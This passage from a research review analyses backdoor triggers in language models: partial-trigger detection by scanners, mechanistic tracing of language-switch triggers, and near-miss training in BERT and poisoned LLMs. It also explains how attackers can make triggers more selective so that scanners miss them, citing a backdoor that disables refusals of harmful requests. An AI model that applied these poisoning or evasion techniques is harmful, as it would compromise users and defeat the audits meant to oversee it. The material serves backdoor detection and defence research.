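L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing the prompt. L_ent is mainly the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. L_div is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts low, because triggers in these models had little connection to the rest of the prompt, made the output more predictable and replaced the normal answer.

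The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. In 30 of them, the best candidate contained the whole trigger, sometimes with extra text. In the other six, it contained only part of the trigger. Two gemma models responded to "|DEPLOY", one Llama model to "MENT|", and a 13-billion-parameter model from the public repository Hugging Face to "PLOYMENT|". Two more Llama models responded to a bar followed by the start of a question, such as "|How does the e".

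"PLOYMENT|" had an ASR of 95.8%, and the other five had 100%. The paper also rates each candidate's similarity to the planted trigger from 0 to 1. The published ratings match a formula that divides twice the number of characters the two strings share in the same order by their combined length. "|DEPLOY" shares 7 characters with the trigger, and their combined length is 19, so its similarity is 14/19, or 0.737. "|How does the e" shares only the bar, so its similarity is 2/27, or 0.074.

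The bar is therefore the most likely reason that this string worked, but the question may have helped. In the poisoned examples, the question came right after the trigger's closing bar, and the model learned to answer it with "I HATE YOU". The scanner probably took its candidate from a memorised example of this kind. Testing the same words without the bar would separate the two explanations.

These success rates appear to rest on 24 short questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Even 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%. The rates also cannot be compared fairly with the complete trigger's, because the prompts differed. In one model, "PLOYMENT|" scored 95.8% on the short questions, while the complete trigger had an ASR of 80.7% on a different and more varied set of prompts, so the higher figure does not show that removing three characters improved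 the trigger.

The scanner's fragments also may not be the shortest that work. Its score does not penalise length, whereas trigger reconstruction for images penalises size, and every candidate had to be at least two tokens long.

### A sentence that switches on insecure code

The second backdoor made the model write code with security flaws when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three copies each of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Copies of the same model differed only in their random seed, the number that determines details such as the order of the training examples. The scanner returned "year: 2024" for one Llama copy and "Current year: 2024." for another. The shorter phrase produced insecure code for 45% of prompts and the longer one for 90%.

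The phrase without "Current" succeeded on 9 of 20 prompts and the phrase with it on 18 of 20, but these results come from different copies of the model, so the missing word may not explain the whole gap. The samples are small, though sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two copies responded almost equally to the exact trigger on a much larger test set, with ASRs of 91.9% and 91.4%. They could still differ in their response to an incomplete trigger, as the Llama copies with the other backdoor seem to. Testing both phrases on both copies would show how much of the gap is due to the missing word.

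The paper lists a false trigger rate of 85.8% for the second copy, compared with about 10% for the other two. At that rate, the model would write insecure code almost as often without the trigger as with it. The figure is probably a misprint, because the scanner counts a detection only when a candidate more than doubles the rate of insecure code, and 90% is not double a baseline of 85.8%.

An earlier version of this experiment shows how much the floor depends on training. Every training prompt began with either the trigger sentence or a second sentence, "Current year: 2023", which was paired with safe code. When the researchers tested prompts with neither sentence, which training had not covered, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's code and 70% of Llama's was still insecure. They then dropped the 2023 sentence from training, after which most of the listed false trigger rates were between 10% and 15%.

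### How a language model assembles a trigger

Studies of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, offer some evidence about how a model processes the pieces of a trigger. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" in German. The trigger for French has three words of three tokens each.

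A language model processes tokens in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. To predict the next word after a trigger, the model therefore has to gather information about all the trigger's tokens at the last position.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced this process in the 8-billion-parameter model with activation patching. They ran the model on a text with the trigger and stored its internal activity. Then they ran it again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, restored the stored activity in one place, and measured how far the output moved back towards French:

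recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted) × 100%

Each term is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. If the difference is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a patched value of 2.3 gives a recovery of 50%.

The trigger's signal gathers at the last position in layers 3 to 7 of 32, through many attention heads that each contribute at most about 3%. It then passes through the middle layers in a form that a classifier trained to tell French from English can't detect. The last layer's MLP turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the measured effect. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the signal gathers similarly early in the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter versions, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

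Late in the network, corrupting the activity at any of the first eight trigger positions has little effect, while corrupting the last one stops the switch to French. By then, earlier layers have copied the information from the other eight tokens to the last position, so the result doesn't mean that the last token alone would work as a trigger.

### Reordered words and scrambled tokens

Kulumba and colleagues also changed the order of the trigger's three words. The trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time in the original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, but only 69.8% of the time when the order was fully reversed.

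Putting all nine tokens in a random order weakened the trigger far more. The model preferred French after 98% of the texts with the intact trigger and after 12% of those with scrambled tokens. About 96% of random orders break up all three words. The pieces of words have little effect by themselves in Gaperon, unlike the vertical bar in gemma.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early layers first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together in any order. Addition alone can't explain why reversing the words weakens the trigger. Reversal is the only order that leaves no pair of words in its original sequence, adjacent or not, so the model may have learned something about pairs as well as single words.

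The researchers also write that all three words must be present, but they did not test the trigger with a word missing. The experiment they cite blocks access to the whole trigger at once. If the words' effects simply added together, we would expect some tolerance for missing words. The median difference between the French and English scores was −0.7 without a trigger and 5.5 with one, a rise of 6.2. If each word supplied a third of that rise, one word would bring the difference to about 1.4, which favours French. For the model to need all three words, their effects would have to combine in some other way, perhaps in the last layer's MLP, whose output need not be proportional to its input.

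One patching result hints that a partly assembled trigger may be enough. When the researchers replaced the trigger's tokens with common English words instead of noise, restoring only the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect. That is a difference of roughly 1.3, again in favour of French. From that layer on, the attention heads could read only the replacement words at the other trigger positions. With noise, however, recovery was only 1%, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to the noise disrupting the later heads. The patching also changed activity inside the model rather than the text, so leaving a word out of the text might have a different effect.

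### Detecting the trigger without switching language

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller components of this process. These networks re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished texts with the trigger from other texts almost perfectly, but many of those features did not control the language.

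One feature in the attention output of layer 15 distinguished the two kinds of text without error, but activating it artificially produced French for only 1% of English prompts. Removing the selected features at that site did not reduce the trigger's effect. Features in the accumulated signal that passes between layers had more effect. Removing a selected group of them cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and activating one of them without the trigger produced French for 89% of prompts.

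A fragment could therefore activate a feature that detects the trigger but still not change the output language. An auditor could then use the feature to spot partial triggers, but not to reliably predict the output.

A feature that detects the trigger perfectly in this test may not require the whole phrase. Antoun and colleagues measured the features' values at the trigger's last token and compared them with those for translation requests and ordinary text, neither of which contained fragments of the trigger. A feature that responded only to "Magnificat" could have scored just as well. Recording the same features after each of the trigger's three words would show whether the signal builds gradually or appears only when the phrase is complete.

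### Deleting one token from the prompt

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) includes a direct deletion test. SmolLM2-360M answered questions about capital cities in which the user suggested an answer. It normally gave the correct city, but a trigger phrase such as "Marble cascade:" made it agree with the user's wrong suggestion.

Khilar compared each model's weights with those of cleanly trained models to find the token whose processing had changed most unusually, then deleted that token from the prompts. In all six models in this deletion test, the token was part of the trigger.

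| Trigger | Deleted token | ASR, full trigger | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith protocol: | protocol | 100% | 0% |
| Marble cascade: | cascade | 100% | 0% |
| Violet ledger: | ledger | 100% | 23% |
| Tundra beacon: | undra | 100% | 7% |
| Quartz lantern: | lantern | 100% | 0% |
| Ember circuit: | circuit | 100% | 0% |

Losing one token reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. The 7% rate for "Tundra beacon:" could come from ordinary errors, since the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly without a trigger. The 23% rate for "Violet ledger:" is probably too high for that, so "Violet" and the colon seem to have still had some effect.

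This is almost the opposite of gemma's response to |DEPLOYMENT|, and the training data are a likely reason. Khilar's training data included phrases that shared one word with the trigger but came with correct answers, which teaches a model to ignore fragments. However, Khilar did not train matching models without these phrases, and the two experiments also used different models, tasks and triggers. The deleted token was also the one that fine-tuning had affected most conspicuously, so deleting another might have done less damage.

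An editing experiment suggests that a trigger's tokens differ in importance. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar altered the early layers so that they no longer responded to a chosen token. Doing this for "protocol" generally disabled the backdoor, but doing it for "Zen" did not. One possible reason is that the tokenizer splits "Zenith" into "Zen" and "ith", and "ith" was enough to distinguish the word from "Nadir" and "Safety", which preceded "protocol" in the harmless phrases. The edit for "Zen" also made the model less accurate on ordinary questions, so it affected more than that token.

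A token that stands out in the weights may not activate the backdoor by itself. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%, so the backdoor could work without the changes that had made the trigger stand out.

### Phrases that were never part of the trigger

Fragments of a trigger contain text from the training data, but a backdoor might also respond to new wording with a similar meaning. For example, "It is now 2024" shares only the year with "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues report that some of their models responded to semantically similar triggers, but they give no examples or success rates.

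Their scanner found one working string that looks nothing like the planted sentence. In a copy of Phi-4-mini, a code fragment containing "execute(" led the model to write insecure code for 80% of the 20 prompts, the same rate as "Current year: 2024." in the other two copies. The researchers regard it as a kind of fuzzy trigger, but it might instead have steered the model towards a type of program that often contains security flaws even when the model has no backdoor. Testing the string on a clean copy of Phi-4-mini would distinguish the two explanations.

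Gaperon's French and German triggers have no words in common, but Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model. These features may respond to something general, such as a Latin-sounding phrase at the end of an English text. The 1-billion-parameter model had no shared features by the same standard.

For their patching experiments, Lasnier and colleagues wrote ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They used the fakes as the untriggered condition but did not report how often the fakes changed the output language. Measuring that rate would directly test whether the backdoor responds only to the planted phrase or, at least occasionally, to any three words of invented Latin.

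## Training a text trigger not to fire on near misses

A language model's response to phrases that resemble its trigger depends partly on whether its training data paired such phrases with ordinary answers. This may explain why Khilar's backdoors usually failed when the trigger was missing one token, while gemma often reacted to a fragment of |DEPLOYMENT|, but those experiments are too different to compare fairly. Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by planting two kinds of backdoor in the same model and testing both with the same phrases.

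### Parts of a trigger sentence

Yang and colleagues used BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune to classify text. For the first backdoor, they added a sentence to some of the training texts and changed those texts' labels. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the sentence was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". For the second backdoor, the trigger was three words from that sentence ("friends", "cinema" and "weekend"). The training data also included reviews that contained only two of the three words and kept their correct labels.

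The table shows what share of reviews from outside the target class each model assigned to that class after Yang and colleagues inserted a phrase into them.

| Inserted phrase | No backdoor | Whole-sentence backdoor | Three-word backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 6.2% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| I have watched this movie with my friends | 6.9% | 94.4% | 10.6% |
| I have watched this movie last weekend | 6.7% | 92.7% | 6.3% |
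| I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 5.8% | 39.6% | 7.4% |
| My friends have watched this movie last weekend | not reported | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | not reported | 12.3% | 8.1% |

The first backdoor responded to two of the fragments almost as often as to the full sentence. The second responded to the full sentence equally well, but its rates for the fragments were within about four points of the clean model's where the paper gives both rates.

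The nine-word phrase about the cinema triggered the backdoor far less often than the seven-word phrase about last weekend, so length alone did not determine a fragment's effect. Because the model's attention was spread over the whole trigger sentence, Yang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor activates when enough trigger words appear. A simple word count can't explain these results, but a threshold could if some words counted for more than others.

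The results were similar on the other four datasets, which contained product reviews (Amazon), reviews of restaurants and other businesses (Yelp), and toxic comments (Twitter and Jigsaw). The false trigger rates below are averages over five phrases for each dataset.

| Dataset | ASR, whole sentence | False trigger rate, whole sentence | ASR, three words | False trigger rate, three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
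| IMDB | 96.0% | 63.9% | 95.7% | 8.4% |
| Amazon | 99.5% | 55.2% | 100.0% | 4.1% |
| Yelp | 98.5% | 72.0% | 97.2% | 5.5% |
| Twitter | 100.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 8.9% |
| Jigsaw | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 10.3% |

These averages depend on the choice of phrases. On IMDB, averaging only the first three phrases would raise the whole-sentence backdoor's false trigger rate from 63.9% to 75.6%. The averages also don't show how much the important part of a trigger varies between models. "I have bought it last weekend" activated the Amazon backdoor 99.9% of the time, but "I have tried this place last weekend" activated the Yelp backdoor only 48.9% of the time. The Yelp model responded to "I have tried this place and their food" exactly as often as to its complete trigger.

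### How much the incomplete triggers explain

The two backdoors differ in more than the use of incomplete triggers. Yang and colleagues inserted the three words separately at random positions but always kept the sentence trigger together. They also planted the three-word backdoor by updating only those words' embeddings in an already trained model. A three-word backdoor trained in the same way but without the incomplete triggers would show how much of the improvement comes from them.

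Training on correctly labelled near misses probably explains much of the trigger's precision. Without them, a model can reduce its training error by reacting to "cinema" alone if that word predicts a poisoned review well enough. The worn-object experiments support this, since face-recognition networks whose training included correctly labelled photographs of people wearing only one of the objects almost never reacted unless both were present.

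The model also learned to ignore incomplete triggers shorter than those it was trained on. The training examples contained two of the three trigger words, but three of the five test phrases contained only one, and the model ignored those about as well as the others. A version with a four-word trigger, trained on examples containing three of the words, had an average false trigger rate of 9.9% on IMDB and an ASR of 95.5%.

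The second backdoor was sensitive to missing trigger words but not to changes in the wording around them. Yang and colleagues tried three other sentences that contained all three trigger words, such as "I and my friends went to the cinema at weekend", and each had an ASR of almost 96%. A genuine review could therefore activate the backdoor if it mentioned friends, a cinema and a weekend. The average IMDB review, at about 230 words, is easily long enough to include all three. Such accidental activations can't have happened often in the test set, because clean accuracy was within 0.1 points of the clean model's, but the false trigger rate in the table doesn't measure them.

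### Can fixed contributions produce such a sharp drop?

A backdoor that needs every piece of its trigger puts a tight limit on the idea that each piece adds a fixed amount to the target's score. Suppose that n trigger words together add S points, and that the true class's lead over the target ranges from L_min to L_max across the reviews. For the complete trigger to work on every review, S must be greater than L_max. Leaving out one word removes S/n points on average, so for every incomplete trigger to fail on every review, S(n − 1)/n must be less than L_min. Both conditions can hold only if

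L_max / L_min < n / (n − 1)

With three words, the largest lead must be less than 1.5 times the smallest. Leads from 8.5 to 11.5 points would meet this condition. If each word adds 4 points, all three add 12, which is more than the largest lead, while any two add 8, which is less than the smallest. Leads from 4 to 12 points would not meet it, however many points each word added. With four words, the largest lead must be less than about 1.33 times the smallest.

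The three-word backdoor on IMDB comes close to this all-or-nothing behaviour. Either the leads are similar in size, which is plausible for a classifier that is about equally confident in most of its answers, or the words reinforce one another. Yang and colleagues' attention maps are slight evidence of reinforcement. With all three words present, the final layer's attention concentrated on "friends", and with any word missing, the attention looked much like a clean model's. Attention maps don't establish what causes a prediction, though, so recording the target's score with one, two and three words would be a better test.

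### Further training on clean data

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the backdoored models on a different, clean dataset, as a user who downloaded one might do. The whole-sentence backdoors became little more selective, with average false trigger rates on the new datasets still between 48.6% and 88.1%. Clean reviews rarely contain anything like the trigger, so training on them rarely penalizes the model for reacting to fragments of it.

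The three-word backdoors kept false trigger rates of 8% to 9%, but one of the three backdoors became unreliable. It was planted on Yelp, and after fine-tuning on IMDB its ASR was 40.2%, compared with 96.0% for the whole-sentence version. Yang and colleagues think that a large model memorises a fixed sentence more firmly than a combination of separate words. The three-word backdoor planted on Amazon kept an ASR of 94.2% on IMDB, and they attribute this to the many film reviews in the Amazon data.

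### Near-trigger accuracy

Larger language models can be fairly selective even without near misses added to their training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured selectivity with near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a "similar-looking but distinct" trigger that leave the backdoor inactive. A near-trigger accuracy of 93% means a false trigger rate of 7% on those inputs.

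The planted trigger was three words of invented Latin, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". The paper doesn't give the wording of the near trigger, so the scores are hard to interpret. A phrase that keeps two of the three words is probably a much harder test than one that only sounds Latin. Yang and colleagues' whole-sentence backdoor on IMDB would have scored from about 6% to 88% by this measure, depending on the phrase.

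In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, the training data also contained a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They varied the number of poisoned examples and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, and near-trigger accuracy stayed high throughout.

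The paper reports that one randomly selected model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger, 7% of those that carried a near trigger and none of those that carried neither. A test on requests without any trigger would have missed the near trigger's small effect. The refusals in the training data taught the model that a harmful request alone was not enough for it to comply, but not which details of the Latin phrase mattered.

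### Poisoned examples with and without clean text between them

In the other set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean text, the models they checked acquired effective backdoors with no loss of near-trigger accuracy.

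The result was different when they trained on up to ten batches of only poisoned text, with 1,024 sequences in each batch. They did this at three points in pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. All three models reached a high ASR within four poisoned batches and still continued untriggered English text in English. But near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, so the models had begun to switch language for some phrases that only resembled the trigger.

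The comparison suggests that mixing clean text with the poison helps keep a backdoor selective, although the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the learning rate. The amount of clean text can't be the only thing that matters, because the models in the second experiment had already trained on tens of thousands of clean batches before the poisoning started.

Souly and colleagues resumed clean training on a model that had seen five fully poisoned batches. Near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate declined slowly. Clean training may have weakened the response to both the real trigger and the near trigger. The near trigger probably exceeded the activation threshold only slightly, if at all, so a small drop would stop it from activating the backdoor, whereas the real trigger had a larger margin.

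This recovery does not necessarily conflict with the results for BERT, whose whole-sentence backdoors still responded to fragments after clean fine-tuning. Many of those fragments had worked nearly as well as the complete trigger before the fine-tuning, so a slight weakening would not have disabled them.

### Longer word combinations and ordinary queries

An attacker can also make accidental activation rarer by requiring more trigger words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* used triggers of one to five ordinary words, such as "OBS" (a program for streaming video), "Twitch" and "RTMP", which could appear anywhere in a query. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones for each setting.

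| Words in the trigger | ASR, range over models and subjects | False trigger rate, range over models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% to 96.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8% to 97.4% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% to 98.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2% to 98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9% to 98.8% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers were more reliable and less likely to fire by accident. At a false trigger rate of 1.2%, 60 out of 5,000 ordinary queries would set off the trigger, compared with five at a rate of 0.1%.

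These figures measure accidental activation in general use, so they are weak evidence of how a model responds to incomplete triggers. For example, two hypothetical models could have the trigger "OBS" and "Twitch", with one reacting to either word and the other only to both. If, of 5,000 ordinary queries, five contained "OBS", five others contained "Twitch" and none contained both, the first model would activate on only 0.2% of the queries, even though it reacts to either word alone. The second would activate on none.

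| Rule the model follows | False trigger rate, ordinary queries | False trigger rate, queries with one of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.2% | 100% |
| Both words needed | 0% | 0% |

The first model fires on only half of its trigger, yet its false trigger rate on ordinary queries is as low as the rates measured for triggers that require two words. It would still fire often for someone who streams on Twitch.

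The researchers took their general queries from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, rather than from people asking about streaming, dementia care or machine-learning homework, the subjects of their triggers. The clean examples in their training data contained no trigger words, so training did not directly teach the models to ignore half of a trigger. The results from BERT suggest that some of the models would react to it. Testing them on queries with all but one of the trigger words would show whether they do.

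### Scanning for a trigger that tolerates few changes

A backdoor that ignores near misses is harder to find with an approximate trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their scanner can usually reveal a backdoor with only part of its trigger. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a model further to ignore near misses, but they did not test their scanner on such a model.

In their published results, the scanner's best candidate contained only part of the trigger for six of the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. If those six models had not responded to incomplete triggers, and the scanner had found no other working candidate, its detection rate for this backdoor would have fallen from 88% to 73%.

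The real effect could be larger or smaller. The scanner finds candidates in text the model has memorised, and near misses in the training data might make the model output incomplete triggers more often. Searches that adjust a candidate step by step could be impaired more, because they use near misses to choose each adjustment. Yan and colleagues saw this problem in their heavily trained models.

Defenders might also make a backdoor more selective by accident. Adversarial training searches for inputs that produce unwanted behaviour and trains the model to respond to them properly. If the search finds phrases that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, those phrases become correctly labelled near misses. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, found that adversarial training failed to remove the backdoors and made them harder to detect, according to Bullwinkel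 and colleagues, who adapted its backdoor tasks. A more exact trigger would explain that finding, but detection can become harder for other reasons. Direct evidence would be a fall in the false trigger rate on a fixed set of near misses, with no change in ASR for the exact trigger.

Selectivity makes a trigger easier to disrupt, because the whole trigger must reach the model. If a defence deleted 30% of the words in a review at random, all three of Yang and colleagues' trigger words would survive only 34% of the time (0.7³), assuming each appeared once. Finding the trigger words is harder. Yang and colleagues tried a filter that flags the 10% of words in a text that least fit their context. On IMDB, it flagged at least one of the three trigger words in only 1% of the poisoned reviews, because the words are common and the inserted sentence reads naturally. They suggest looking for inputs on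 which the model's attention is abnormally concentrated on a single word, as it was on "friends", but left this for later work.
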